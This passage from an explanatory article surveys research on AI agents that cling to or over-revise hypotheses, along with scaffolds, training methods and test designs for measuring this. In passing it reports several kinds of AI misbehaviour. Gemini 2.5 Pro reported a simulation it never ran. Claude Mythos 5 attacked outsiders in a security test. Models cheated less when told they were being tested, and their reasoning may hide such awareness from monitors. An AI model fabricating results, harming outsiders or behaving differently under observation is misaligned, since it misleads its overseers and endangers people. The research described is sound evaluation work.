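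In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the posterior, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported the results of a simulation it had never run. The researchers then told it not to simulate, and its approximations were too crude. When they let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
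|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.27 |

The two zeros would do lasting damage in a long investigation, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

ProteinWorld also leaves out the hardest part of the shop's investigation, which is thinking of the possible causes and judging how well each one predicts the evidence. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, so the model couldn't overlook a cause or choose a likelihood that suited the hypothesis it favoured. In 20 Questions the model thinks of the animals itself, but the test checks only whether its probabilities are consistent with its own likelihoods. An agent would pass if it gave the early losses a likelihood of 0.4 under the release hypothesis and then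 multiplied correctly.

Filbry and colleagues also asked three models about related future events and looked for probabilities that contradicted each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88 per cent chance that it would not. For almost every combination of model and test, over half the scenarios contained a contradiction. When the models could see their earlier answers in the same conversation, the share of scenarios with a contradiction fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

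Some of this inconsistency is noise, because the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness and counted every contradiction, however small. Consistency is also easy when the model's previous answer of 35 per cent is in the same conversation, since it only has to subtract from 100. But a long-running agent's sessions are like separate conversations, so a new session that doesn't receive the old probabilities may produce different ones without any new evidence. Filbry and colleagues therefore favour loose scaffolds that let the model reason and run code but keep an explicit record of its beliefs.

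They also found that one strict scaffold, BED-LLM, no longer helped three recent reasoning models play 20 Questions. A simple prompt worked about as well. In BED-LLM, the model suggests animals and questions, but the only probabilities it gives are how likely an answer is for one animal at a time. A program uses these to calculate the probability of each animal and the expected information gain of each question. The simple prompt told the model to list up to ten possible animals, propose up to ten questions, and ask the one with the highest expected information gain. The experiment therefore compares enforcing a procedure with telling the model to follow one.

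### Instructions and written aims

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two instructions meant to reduce confirmation bias in Wason's number task. The model had up to 45 turns to test numbers of its own and guess the hidden rule. One instruction told it to take a property of its last example and build a new one with the opposite property. The other told it to look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't.

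With these instructions, the average success rate of the six models that reasoned before answering rose from 42 to 56 per cent. For the five that answered without reasoning, asking them to think in opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 per cent, but asking for two rules lowered it to 13 per cent, perhaps because they had more to keep track of.

Reasoning alone did not make models test their guesses more fairly. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B tested about one example that contradicted its guess for every two that fitted. With reasoning, it found the rule more often but tested only one contradicting example for every seven that fitted. A model can therefore calculate posteriors well and still need a reminder to look for contrary evidence.

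The task does favour such reminders, because its hidden rules are mostly broad. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, testing an example that fits the guess can also refute it. Instructions can also do harm, as Bertran and colleagues found when they told agents to look for analyses that supported a hypothesis.

Some developers also write down general aims for how a model should think. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have. It says that honesty includes "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". It also asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official positions, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

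A model that met these aims would avoid both lock-in and over-revision, but the document is not evidence that Claude meets them. An agent can misread a log, arrive at a probability of 0.6, and report it honestly. To measure the passage's effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, then compare the two versions on investigations where the correct revision is known.

### Rewarding the handling of evidence

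Reinforcement learning often rewards an agent only for its final answer. An agent that blames the release in the first hour and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that checked the order log, so training can reinforce premature commitment.

One alternative is to train the model to imitate a reasoner that handles evidence correctly. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Nature Communications, 2026), Qiu and colleagues trained a model to imitate an assistant that follows Bayes' rule. This assistant stays uncertain when the evidence is thin, so a model that imitates it should learn to do the same. The method requires tasks for which a program can calculate what the assistant should believe.

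In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reward each step according to the evidence the agent has at that point. In one of their games, an object is hidden under one of four cups. If the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the program running the game can calculate that cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. Lifting another cup then scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores about −7, even if the object is there.

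The researchers trained three models this way and tested them on three sets of visual puzzles, two of which did not appear in training. Every model improved on every set, by 17.1 per cent on average. Training that rewarded only the final answer made the models worse on average.

Before each move, the agents listed the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, the untrained models still committed to one 3 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and puzzles. The trained models did so only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of the time.

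The trained models had not learned to read the evidence better. Their lists of possible answers were not consistently more accurate, their moves were no more informative, and their answers were no more accurate than the untrained models' when both had the same amount of evidence. Similar training might stop the shop's agent from announcing a cause too early, but probably wouldn't correct its view of the timestamps. It would also be hard to arrange, because the method needs a simulator that can calculate the exact posterior. The puzzles contained no misleading observations, and the agents could see all their earlier actions and observations instead of depending on notes as a long-running agent does.

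Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on the behaviour that their instructions had produced, so that the models would behave this way without the instructions. The trained models showed less confirmation bias in the Blicket test, a different task in which a player works out which objects activate a machine. They also became better at correcting their own wrong solutions to mathematical problems.

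### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

A scaffold can require the agent to state its beliefs and then restrict how they change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi do this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which they tested on research questions about crystal structures. It works as follows:

1. The agent registers a hypothesis with a testable prediction, a prior and a written reason for the prior.
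2. It runs a test and attaches the result, marking it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.
3. If the result comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent certifies that the test was adequate and the result valid. Without this certificate, the program records the result but leaves the probability unchanged.
4. The agent states a new probability and gives its reasons. The program does not calculate this figure.
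5. The program accepts the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but has to say why.
6. The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge several, but only after each has received some evidence or a verdict.

The program never deletes an entry, so a reader can follow each hypothesis from beginning to end. In one run, a hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, while a plausible textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

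The protocol makes the agent's reasoning easier to check, but Takahara and Mizoguchi compared only how agents worked with and without it. They did not test whether it makes the conclusions more accurate. The ordinary agent's lack of explicit belief updates is partly due to the design of the comparison, because the protocol's tools log every update, while a language model had to look for updates in the ordinary agent's free text.

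The third step can also allow lock-in because the agent decides which results count. The shop's agent could attach the order log to the release hypothesis, refuse to certify it because of the timestamps, and keep the hypothesis's probability at 0.6. In the three research tasks, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended up as "supported". The researchers acknowledge that the agent may have chosen its high priors well or tested those hypotheses too gently. They suggest having a separate auditor do the certification, who could work directly from the log.

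### EvoBelief's evidence ledger

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to determine what counts as evidence. The system predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. If the result is unexpected, the system forms hypotheses such as "if the door is unlocked, pushing it will open it", and it can keep several competing hypotheses.

Before an experiment, EvoBelief specifies what would support each hypothesis and what would count against it. Afterwards, it compares the result with each saved prediction. If the required conditions were not met, it records the test as inconclusive. If every competing hypothesis predicted the result, the result does not support any of them.

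These results go into a permanent ledger, along with the occasion and the objects involved. The surprise that suggested a hypothesis is never enough for it to guide the agent's actions in later tasks. The hypothesis normally needs support from at least two occasions, with different objects. At least one of these results must come from a situation that the hypothesis did not influence.

Counterexamples first narrow the conditions under which a rule applies. If too little support remains, the agent stops using the rule, but the evidence stays in the ledger in case later results restore the rule. EvoBelief retires a rule only when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support. This gives some protection against both over-revision and lock-in.

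The researchers tested revision most directly in MiniGrid, a simple game in which the agent must find the key that opens a door, then lift a box in the next room. After 20 of the 40 rounds, they changed which key worked without telling the agent. The comparison system used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but could not act on learned rules.

| Version of the game | Comparison system, before the change | After | EvoBelief, before the change | After |
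|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only if the door is shut | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| The door needs a second push | 1.7% | 0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| An easier control version | 48.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |

EvoBelief therefore improved final results. It also raised success in simulated household tasks from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8 to 76.1 per cent with GPT-5.4. These gains combine the effects of learning rules and revising them. The results after the key changed are better evidence of revision, because EvoBelief had to abandon a rule that had been working.

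These games suit the method because the agent can repeat a test over many rounds. The shop's agent is investigating one set of losses, and its evidence is noisier. For tasks with one long episode, Wang and colleagues accept a hypothesis after a single new test, provided the system saved the prediction beforehand. In one such task, the agent had to work out a hidden law from measurements of crystals and use it to tune a reactor. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal versions and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other agents completed none. The shop's agent could apply the same rule by saving a prediction that orders will disappear the next time the clean-up program runs.

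### EpiCompass

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, a system that makes an agent reconsider all its hypotheses after each experiment. The system checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then assigns the hypotheses probabilities that sum to 1.

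EpiCompass arranges the agent's hypotheses in a tree that records which conflicts each revision resolves and which earlier results it no longer explains. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the model drafts four and chooses one based on novelty and fit with the evidence. When the agent first submits a final answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree, and the agent can confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

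With the same limits on experiments, EpiCompass improved final results for all three models tested. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, it found the correct law 5.6 to 15.3 percentage points more often than an ordinary agent did. These results are a reason to doubt Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from comparing two simple scaffolds, that scaffolds matter little.

The researchers also looked for runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, such failures fell from 15.7 per cent of 243 runs to 9.5 per cent, a drop of about 15 runs. The analysis has no category for over-revision, so it can't show whether the agents also abandoned correct hypotheses more often.

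To find out which parts of the system helped, the researchers removed them one after another:

| Version, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Correct physical laws | Correct laws of chemical reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Also without the final review | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Also without choosing among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% |

Belief updates made the largest difference in chemistry, but in physics, choosing among several new hypotheses helped more. Much of the gain in physics may therefore come from thinking of better explanations. On the simplest physics problems, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 82.4 per cent without the belief updates. Removing the parts in a different order might have changed how much each appeared to contribute.

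The final review may need to show the agent its evidence. Sin and colleagues found that a scaffold that simply rejected the first answer did not solve early commitment, because it could not determine whether the agent had seen enough.

Better predictions do not always come with better explanations. On a benchmark of invented physical worlds, EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth of the ordinary agent's, but its explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.51 against 0.54. This matters to the shop's owner, who wants to know why the losses happen as well as when.

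*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved both on the same benchmark by having the agent maintain several causal models, each specifying what affects what and how. Each model makes a prediction before an experiment, and the agent chooses the experiments on which the predictions differ most. A revised model has to account for the earlier results as well as the latest one. With GPT-5.5, the explanation score rose from 52 to 75 per cent, and the agent used about a quarter fewer experiments.

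### Dividing the work

For the shop's agent, a sensible division is to have a reasoning model choose the checks and calculate the probabilities with code, while the scaffold keeps the record. More reasoning can't recover a probability that is missing from the model's text. A later session also can't verify that an agent made a prediction before seeing the result unless something outside the model saved it at the time. The scaffold can save both the probabilities and the predictions without controlling how the agent investigates.

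The program should also keep any result that the agent refuses to count and pass the dispute to a reviewer who doesn't know the leading hypothesis. This would address the weakness in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol without forcing the agent to accept every faulty measurement. Training is more practical for companies that build models than for those that only use them, and it will be most useful where the builders can simulate investigations with known posteriors.

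The right amount of procedure will change with the model. BED-LLM's restrictions brought no clear benefit with models only a year or two newer than those it was built for. Weaker models, however, can fail to follow a procedure at all. With the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis it proposed, but GPT-5.4-mini left 36 per cent of its hypotheses open on average. In one of GPT-4.1's three runs, the agent ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. A developer who changes the model should therefore retest the agent with and without each rule.

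## Building a test for lock-in

An agent can get the right answer without understanding why it is right, so counting right answers is not enough to compare an agent with and without a rule.

In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a puzzle in which 100 children had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher had told the children to match the colours of keys and boxes, but the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. 66 per cent of the children opened every box, but only 15 per cent then applied the true rule to new boxes. Programs that used language models to propose rules had a similar gap between opening the boxes and learning the rule. With DeepSeek V3.2, the program could open all the boxes but never found the true rule.

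A final-answer score also doesn't distinguish lock-in from over-revision. Suppose two agents each start with the right hypothesis in 60 of 100 cases. One never changes its mind and scores 60. The other corrects 20 of its 40 wrong hypotheses but abandons 20 of its 60 right ones, so it also scores 60.

A test therefore has to record what the agent believed before and after the important findings. It also needs a comparison between runs that differ in only one respect. Five comparisons cover the main ways in which an agent could get stuck:

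| Design | What varies | What stays the same | Result that suggests lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late evidence | Strength of a late finding against the leading hypothesis | Everything before that finding | The strong finding barely lowers the agent's probability |
| Order | The order in which the agent reads the evidence | The evidence itself | The agent favours whichever hypothesis had the early support |
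| Inherited theory | Whether the agent or another agent gets credit for the theory | The theory, the reasons and the evidence | The agent keeps the theory longer when it seems to be its own |
| Working notes | Whether the notes mention the rivals | The recorded evidence | The agent keeps the leading hypothesis longer without the rivals |
| Hidden change | Whether the environment changes partway through | The history up to that point | The agent continues with a method that has stopped working |

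### Strong and weak evidence arriving late

The shop's agent has run for 100 steps, and only the release and the disk are still in question. The evidence so far supports a probability of 0.8 for the release, or odds of 4 to 1. The experimenter saves the run at this point and continues it in two versions.

In one version, the disk is failing. The agent learns that orders also disappear on a server that never received the release, and this evidence is 40 times as probable if the disk is at fault. The odds become 10 to 1 for the disk, so the agent's probability that the release is the cause should fall to about 0.09. In the other version, the release is the cause, and the agent learns only that the disk is older than it had thought. If this evidence is 1.5 times as probable under the disk hypothesis, the probability that the release is the cause should fall to about 0.73.

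An agent that still gives the release a probability of 0.7 after the strong finding is locked in. If it lowers the probability to 0.3 after the weak finding, it has over-revised. Without the weak finding, an agent that changed its mind at every objection would pass the test. The two findings should be the same length and come from the same kind of source, so that the agent has to judge their content.

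The experimenter also has to choose how the finding reaches the agent. Showing it to the agent directly tests how the agent interprets evidence. Leaving it in a log that the agent could open with one query also tests whether the agent looks for evidence. The test should record whether the agent opened the log, because an agent that never looks needs a different remedy from one that looks and explains the finding away.

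In some runs, the agent won't favour the release at step 100, so those runs can't show whether it would abandon that hypothesis. The experimenter should exclude them before the split. Excluding runs afterwards could bias the comparison, because the late finding might affect which runs remain.

### Placing the refutation after 10, 100 or 500 steps

The same design can test whether agents become less willing to drop a hypothesis as a run goes on. The experimenter places the strong finding after 10 steps in some runs, after 100 in others and after 500 in the rest, keeping its wording and the other evidence the same. If agents drop the release hypothesis in most runs with an early refutation but keep it in most runs with a late one, they become more persistent as the run gets longer.

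The extra steps must not contain evidence about the cause, because an agent that spends 490 more steps finding signs of a faulty release should become harder to persuade, and one that spends them reading clean files from the release should become easier to persuade. The filler could be work whose results are equally probable under every hypothesis, such as formatting the shop's monthly accounts. Every run also needs the same number of steps after the refutation, say 50, because an agent that has nearly run out of steps may not have time to reconsider.

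A difference between 10 and 500 steps could still have several causes. The agent's history is longer, it may have summarised that history several times, and the early evidence is further back. Two additional versions would help to separate these causes:

- Half the long runs could use a context window large enough for the whole history. If only the runs with summaries show more persistence, the summaries are the likely cause.
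- The filler could consist of work on a repair for the release in some runs and unrelated work in others. If only the repair makes the agent persist, the cause is probably commitment to that work, since the length is the same.

The weak finding should also appear at all three positions. An agent that has lost track of its early evidence might ignore both the weak and strong findings when they arrive late, or overreact to both because it no longer remembers why it favoured the release. A test that used only the strong finding would make an agent that overreacts look open-minded.

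### Changing the order of the evidence

Rossmo (2021), in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, proposes checking for confirmation bias in police work by changing the order in which the evidence came to light and seeing whether any conclusion changes. If one does, the reasoning is probably flawed, because under Bayes' rule the likelihood ratios have the same product in any order.

One of Rossmo's cases shows why order can matter. After the murder of Gail Miller in Saskatoon in 1969, police first suspected a serial rapist who had been active in the area, but the rapes stopped and that line of inquiry stalled. They turned to a 16-year-old, David Milgaard. A teenage friend of his said she had seen him stab Miller, but only after police had repeatedly questioned her and kept her in jail overnight. After Milgaard's trial, Larry Fisher's wife told police that her husband might be the killer, but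 they dismissed her warning because they already had a conviction. Fisher was the rapist they had first suspected, and DNA linked him to the murder in 1997.

Her warning would probably have had more effect in the first week. Nobody can rerun that investigation to find out, but an experimenter can give many copies of an agent the same case file with its contents in different orders.

The order in which evidence was found is sometimes informative. A witness who comes forward after seeing the suspect's picture in a newspaper is less reliable than one who comes forward before. So the experimenter should change only the reading order and keep each item's original date. The agent also has to receive the whole file. If it chooses its own searches, a different first item may lead it to different evidence, and then a different conclusion could be reasonable.

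### An invented example with 40 case files

Suppose an experimenter has 40 case files, each with a suspect who attracts attention early. An agent reads every file five times in each of two orders, for 400 runs in total. It names the early suspect in 70 per cent of runs when the incriminating evidence comes first and in 45 per cent when that evidence comes last. All these figures are invented.

The difference of 25 percentage points is the order effect. If the agent weighed the evidence the same way in both orders, the effect would be zero, apart from chance. A positive effect means early evidence influences the agent too much compared with late evidence, and a negative effect would mean the reverse, as happened with some students in Price and Dahl's mock investigation. The effect does not show which percentage is closer to correct, because that depends on what the files support.

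The five repeated runs may add much less information than they seem to. In the extreme case, all five runs of a file in a given order agree, and the results look like this:

| Number of files | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Names the suspect | Names the suspect |
| 12 | Does not name him | Does not name him |
| 10 | Names the suspect | Does not name him |
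| Share of files in which it names him | 28 of 40, or 70% | 18 of 40, or 45% |

One run of each file in each order would have given the same table. An analysis that treated all 400 runs as independent would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 34 points for the order effect. With 100 runs of each file in each order, that interval would narrow to 23 to 27 points, even though the agent had still read only 40 files.

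The file should therefore be the unit of analysis. For each file, the experimenter subtracts the share of runs naming the suspect in the second order from the share in the first. Here the result is 1 for ten files and 0 for the other thirty. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, comes from the spread of these 40 differences:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of files) = 0.44 / √40 = 0.07

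A range of about two standard errors on either side of 25 points runs from 11 to 39. The effect is still clearly above zero, but its size is much less certain. In a real test, the five runs on each file would not always agree, so repeating them would help to measure the agent's behaviour on that file. But the experimenter needs more files to learn how the agent behaves on other cases.

Matched cases show whether a remedy improves the agent's judgment or only makes it hesitant. Suppose an instruction to distrust first impressions reduces the order effect from 25 points to 5. The experimenter also has 40 matched files in which the early suspect is guilty and the evidence in his favour is weak. If the agent named him in 90 per cent of runs before the instruction and still does, the instruction has probably helped. If the figure falls to 60 per cent in both orders, the agent is now abandoning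 hypotheses it should keep. The order effect would not reveal this problem, because it would be zero in the matched files.

### Inherited theories and missing rivals

Gemma changed a visible answer more readily when researchers attributed the answer to another model, so an agent may also give up a theory in its notes less readily if it thinks the theory is its own.

To test this, an experimenter could save a run after the agent has settled on the release, then continue it twice, labeling the notes "your notes from earlier today" in one continuation and "notes from another agent" in the other. The theory, the reasons and the recorded evidence are identical. The experimenter also tells the agent both times that the notes include everything their author saw, because an agent might otherwise reasonably trust another agent's theory on the grounds that its author could have known more. Both continuations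 then receive the same strong finding against the release.

If the agent keeps the release theory more often when the notes seem to be its own, ownership contributes to lock-in. The opposite result is also possible, since an agent might treat a colleague's theory as already checked. Changing only the label is better than comparing an agent that formed the theory with one that didn't, because those two agents might differ in how plausible they find the theory.

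Testing the notes themselves requires two versions of the same record. One lists the release, the disk and the payment partner as hypotheses with their current probabilities. The other gives the same evidence and the same probability for the release, but does not name the rival hypotheses. Each new session starts from one version and then receives the late finding. Both versions should be about the same length, so that a better result can't be due to the agent having more text.

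The experimenter should record the probability the agent gives the release separately from whether it names another cause. Suppose an agent without the list of rivals lowers the release to 0.1 and writes "cause unknown". It has revised correctly, although it may need help thinking of the disk. If it keeps the release at 0.6 because it can't think of another cause, the missing list has contributed to lock-in. The weak finding is also useful here, because it can show whether a list of rivals encourages an agent to switch when it shouldn't.

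The experimenter writes the notes in these tests, so the tests show how leaving out rival hypotheses affects a later session, but not how often an agent would leave them out. The experimenter can measure that by letting the agent summarise its own work and checking which rivals are still in the summary.

### Tools that silently stop working

In the hidden-change design, the agent's belief is correct at first and then becomes false. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents handled requests to arrange meetings and had three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All the tools appeared to do the same job, but only one group worked at any time, and the others returned a bare failure message.

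Group A worked for the first 15 turns, where a turn is one request from the user, and group B worked for the next 25. Ye saved each run and continued it in three ways: B kept working in the control version, A returned in the second, and group C worked for the first time in the third. Ye split each of these runs in the same way 25 turns later and ended the test after 90 turns. Ye created 16 shared starts for each of four models.

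| Model | Tasks completed in turns 41–65 if B keeps working | If A works again | If C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The control version matters most for Gemini, which failed a fifth of the tasks even when nothing changed. Compared with the control, the switch to group C lowered Gemini's success rate by 41 percentage points, MiMo's by 40, DeepSeek's by 28 and GPT-5.5's by only 11.

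One DeepSeek run had used group A from the beginning and ignored both changes. When C became the working group, the agent tried two tools from group A and wrote "All failed." It then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did the same for all 25 turns.

An agent has to settle on something before it can be stuck, so not every failure of this kind is lock-in. Ye counted a run as settled if at least 80 per cent of its calls went to group B in the five turns before the change. DeepSeek met this condition in 12 of its 16 starts and Gemini in 10. When these runs later missed the working group, they nearly always went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two starts, so it mostly struggled to find a reliable group at all.

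GPT-5.5 had also settled in only two starts, but it usually called several groups in the same turn. This made it resilient but required extra calls. Ye's main score measures how consistently an agent's calls go to the working group. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 on this score, compared with DeepSeek's 0.38. A developer who looked only at this score would prefer DeepSeek, although GPT-5.5 completed more of the tasks after each change. Ye recommends reporting completed tasks separately from the variety of tools an agent uses.

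With an added instruction to reuse whatever had just worked and switch groups as soon as it failed, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's to 0.74, while the other two models hardly improved. The instruction is nearly ideal for this test because a tool from the working group never fails by accident. In the shop's investigation, where contrary findings are sometimes wrong, the same instruction would make agents revise their hypotheses too readily. Ye suggests making the tools only partly reliable in future tests, so that a single failure does not prove that a tool is from the wrong group.

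The wording of a test can also change the results. In separate tasks, Ye described the tool groups either as parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 used all five groups of cloud-storage tools in every turn with the first description, but about one with the second. An experimenter who rewrites the instructions between two conditions could easily mistake this effect for a change in the agent's openness.

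Ye's data also allow a rough comparison of early and late changes. C first worked at turn 41 in some runs and at turn 66 in others, where A had worked in between. With the later start, completion fell from 87 to 69 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 66 to 44 for DeepSeek and from 39 to 23 for Gemini, but rose from 60 to 68 for MiMo. The runs with the later start also included an extra change and a second period of using group A, so the length of the run may not be the reason for these differences.

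Ye treats each shared start as one unit in the statistics, just as the case file is the unit in the invented example. The test's main limitation for long-running agents is that every agent could read its full history, so it does not show what would happen if a summary recorded only that "group B works".

### AutumnBench

Ye's agents receive a stream of tasks, so they have little reason to explore for its own sake. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests how an agent explores an unfamiliar environment and what it learns. The benchmark has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, with rules such as how plants grow. The agent first experiments without a goal or a score, and can reset the world at any time. It then does one of three tasks: predicting the hidden part of a picture, reaching a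 target arrangement, or playing a version in which one rule changes and reporting when the change happened.

The last task is closest to a test for lock-in. The agent gets full marks for naming the right moment, partial marks for a late answer and none for an answer that comes too early. This penalises both slow revision and false alarms. But the agent knows that a rule will change, which makes it easier to stay alert than in Ye's test or most real work.

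Warrier and colleagues first tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The best of these, o3, scored 27.5 per cent overall. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9 per cent overall. It scored 55.8 per cent on reaching a target, 44.2 per cent on predicting pictures and 19.8 per cent on detecting changes. Humans scored 90.2 per cent.

A typical person would score lower than the human score of 90 per cent, though the figures don't show by how much. Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 people's results for each problem, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail problem, the human score is therefore perfect if about a quarter of the people succeed.

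The models explored differently from people. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. People often reset it and then repeated similar actions, which is a good way to test a hypothesis because it shows whether the same cause has the same effect. Models that triggered more of a world's rules while exploring tended to score higher in that world.

Warrier and colleagues report that models often relied on the rules they had learned even after recognising that new observations contradicted them. Their example from a model's reasoning shows that this can happen, but not how much it lowers the scores. A model can also fail to detect a change because it never learned the original rule. An experimenter could separate these two causes by first asking the agent to predict what the unchanged world will do, and then analysing only the worlds where it predicts well.

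### Familiar cases and frequent questions

A model may already know the answer to a published case. If an experimenter used the Milgaard file, a model that remembered the case could reject the early suspect without weighing any evidence, and so appear free of lock-in. Qin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with their boxes, because the puzzle came from an earlier publication that the models may have seen in training.

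Changing the names is a weak precaution, since the remaining details may identify the case. Writing new cases and keeping them private is safer, as Warrier and colleagues do with some of their problems. The experimenter can also show a model only the opening page of each file and ask who did it. If the model picks the right person much more often than the page justifies, the file is unsuitable.

A model that has read many detective stories may expect the first suspect to be innocent, even in a new case. Including matched cases in which the early suspect is guilty keeps a model from scoring well by relying on this expectation.

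Measuring beliefs can also change them. An experimenter might ask the agent for the probability of every hypothesis after each step, to follow a revision closely. But being asked reminds the agent that rival hypotheses exist and that its confidence could be wrong. Repeated requests might therefore reduce bias, as O'Brien's question about innocence did. The test would then understate lock-in during ordinary work, when nobody asks the agent for probabilities.

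The scaffold can avoid this by saving the run at each point of interest, asking a copy of the agent for its probabilities and then discarding the copy. The original continues without seeing the question. If copying is impractical, the experimenter can question one group of runs after every step and another only at the end. A difference in their final answers would show that the questions had an effect.

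An agent may also act on beliefs that differ from the ones it states when asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a security test. In simulations of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A test for lock-in should therefore record what the agent does next as well as its stated probabilities. An agent that gives the release a probability of 0.1 and then opens another twenty of its files may not have changed its mind in any useful sense, unless those files are the best remaining check.

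### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. In an investigation, it might treat any late contradiction as a planted clue, and so revise its hypothesis readily in the test but not in real use. The matched cases could expose part of this problem, because the model would also take weak contradictions too seriously.

One way to measure the effect is to tell some agents that they are in a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but an experimenter could easily add the same line to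 half the runs in a test for lock-in. If the line makes no difference, however, the agents in the other runs may already have suspected a test.

Experimenters can also search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Ye found explicit references to a test in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 pieces of reasoning and in 37 of MiMo's 44,240. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, which an experimenter would need to know to correct a score.

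Written reasoning may also become harder to rely on. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a test is therefore limited evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

The experimenter can make the model less likely to suspect a test by using logs from real incidents, with their irrelevant messages and unfinished work left in, and by placing the decisive finding among ordinary results. If a model still says it suspects a test, discarding the run would be a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this. An agent that ignores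 a refutation because "this is probably a test" could also mistake a real order log for a test and ignore a refutation there.

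## Scoring the test and telling lock-in from good judgment

Once an experimenter knows what an agent believed before and after a finding, they must work out whether the belief changed by the right amount. This is easiest when the experimenter wrote the case and knows how probable each finding is under each hypothesis. Other measures need less information, but some can miss lock-in.

### The share of the warranted change

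Suppose the shop's agent gives the release hypothesis a probability of 0.7, and the disk is the only rival. The agent then reads three independent findings, each three times as probable if the disk is at fault as if the release is. The odds for the release should fall from 7:3 to 7:81, a probability of about 0.08, but the agent reports 0.6.

Subtracting one probability from another would give a misleading score, because the same evidence changes a probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0 or 1. The logarithm of the odds doesn't have this problem. Each independent finding changes it by a fixed amount, whatever the agent believed before:

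log-odds after = log-odds before + log of each finding's likelihood ratio

share of the warranted change = actual change in log-odds / warranted change in log-odds

The agent's odds fell by a factor of 1.56, from 7/3 to 3/2, when they should have fallen by a factor of 27. Its share of the correct update is log 1.56 / log 27, or about 13 per cent. A share well below 100 per cent suggests lock-in, and one well above it suggests over-revision.

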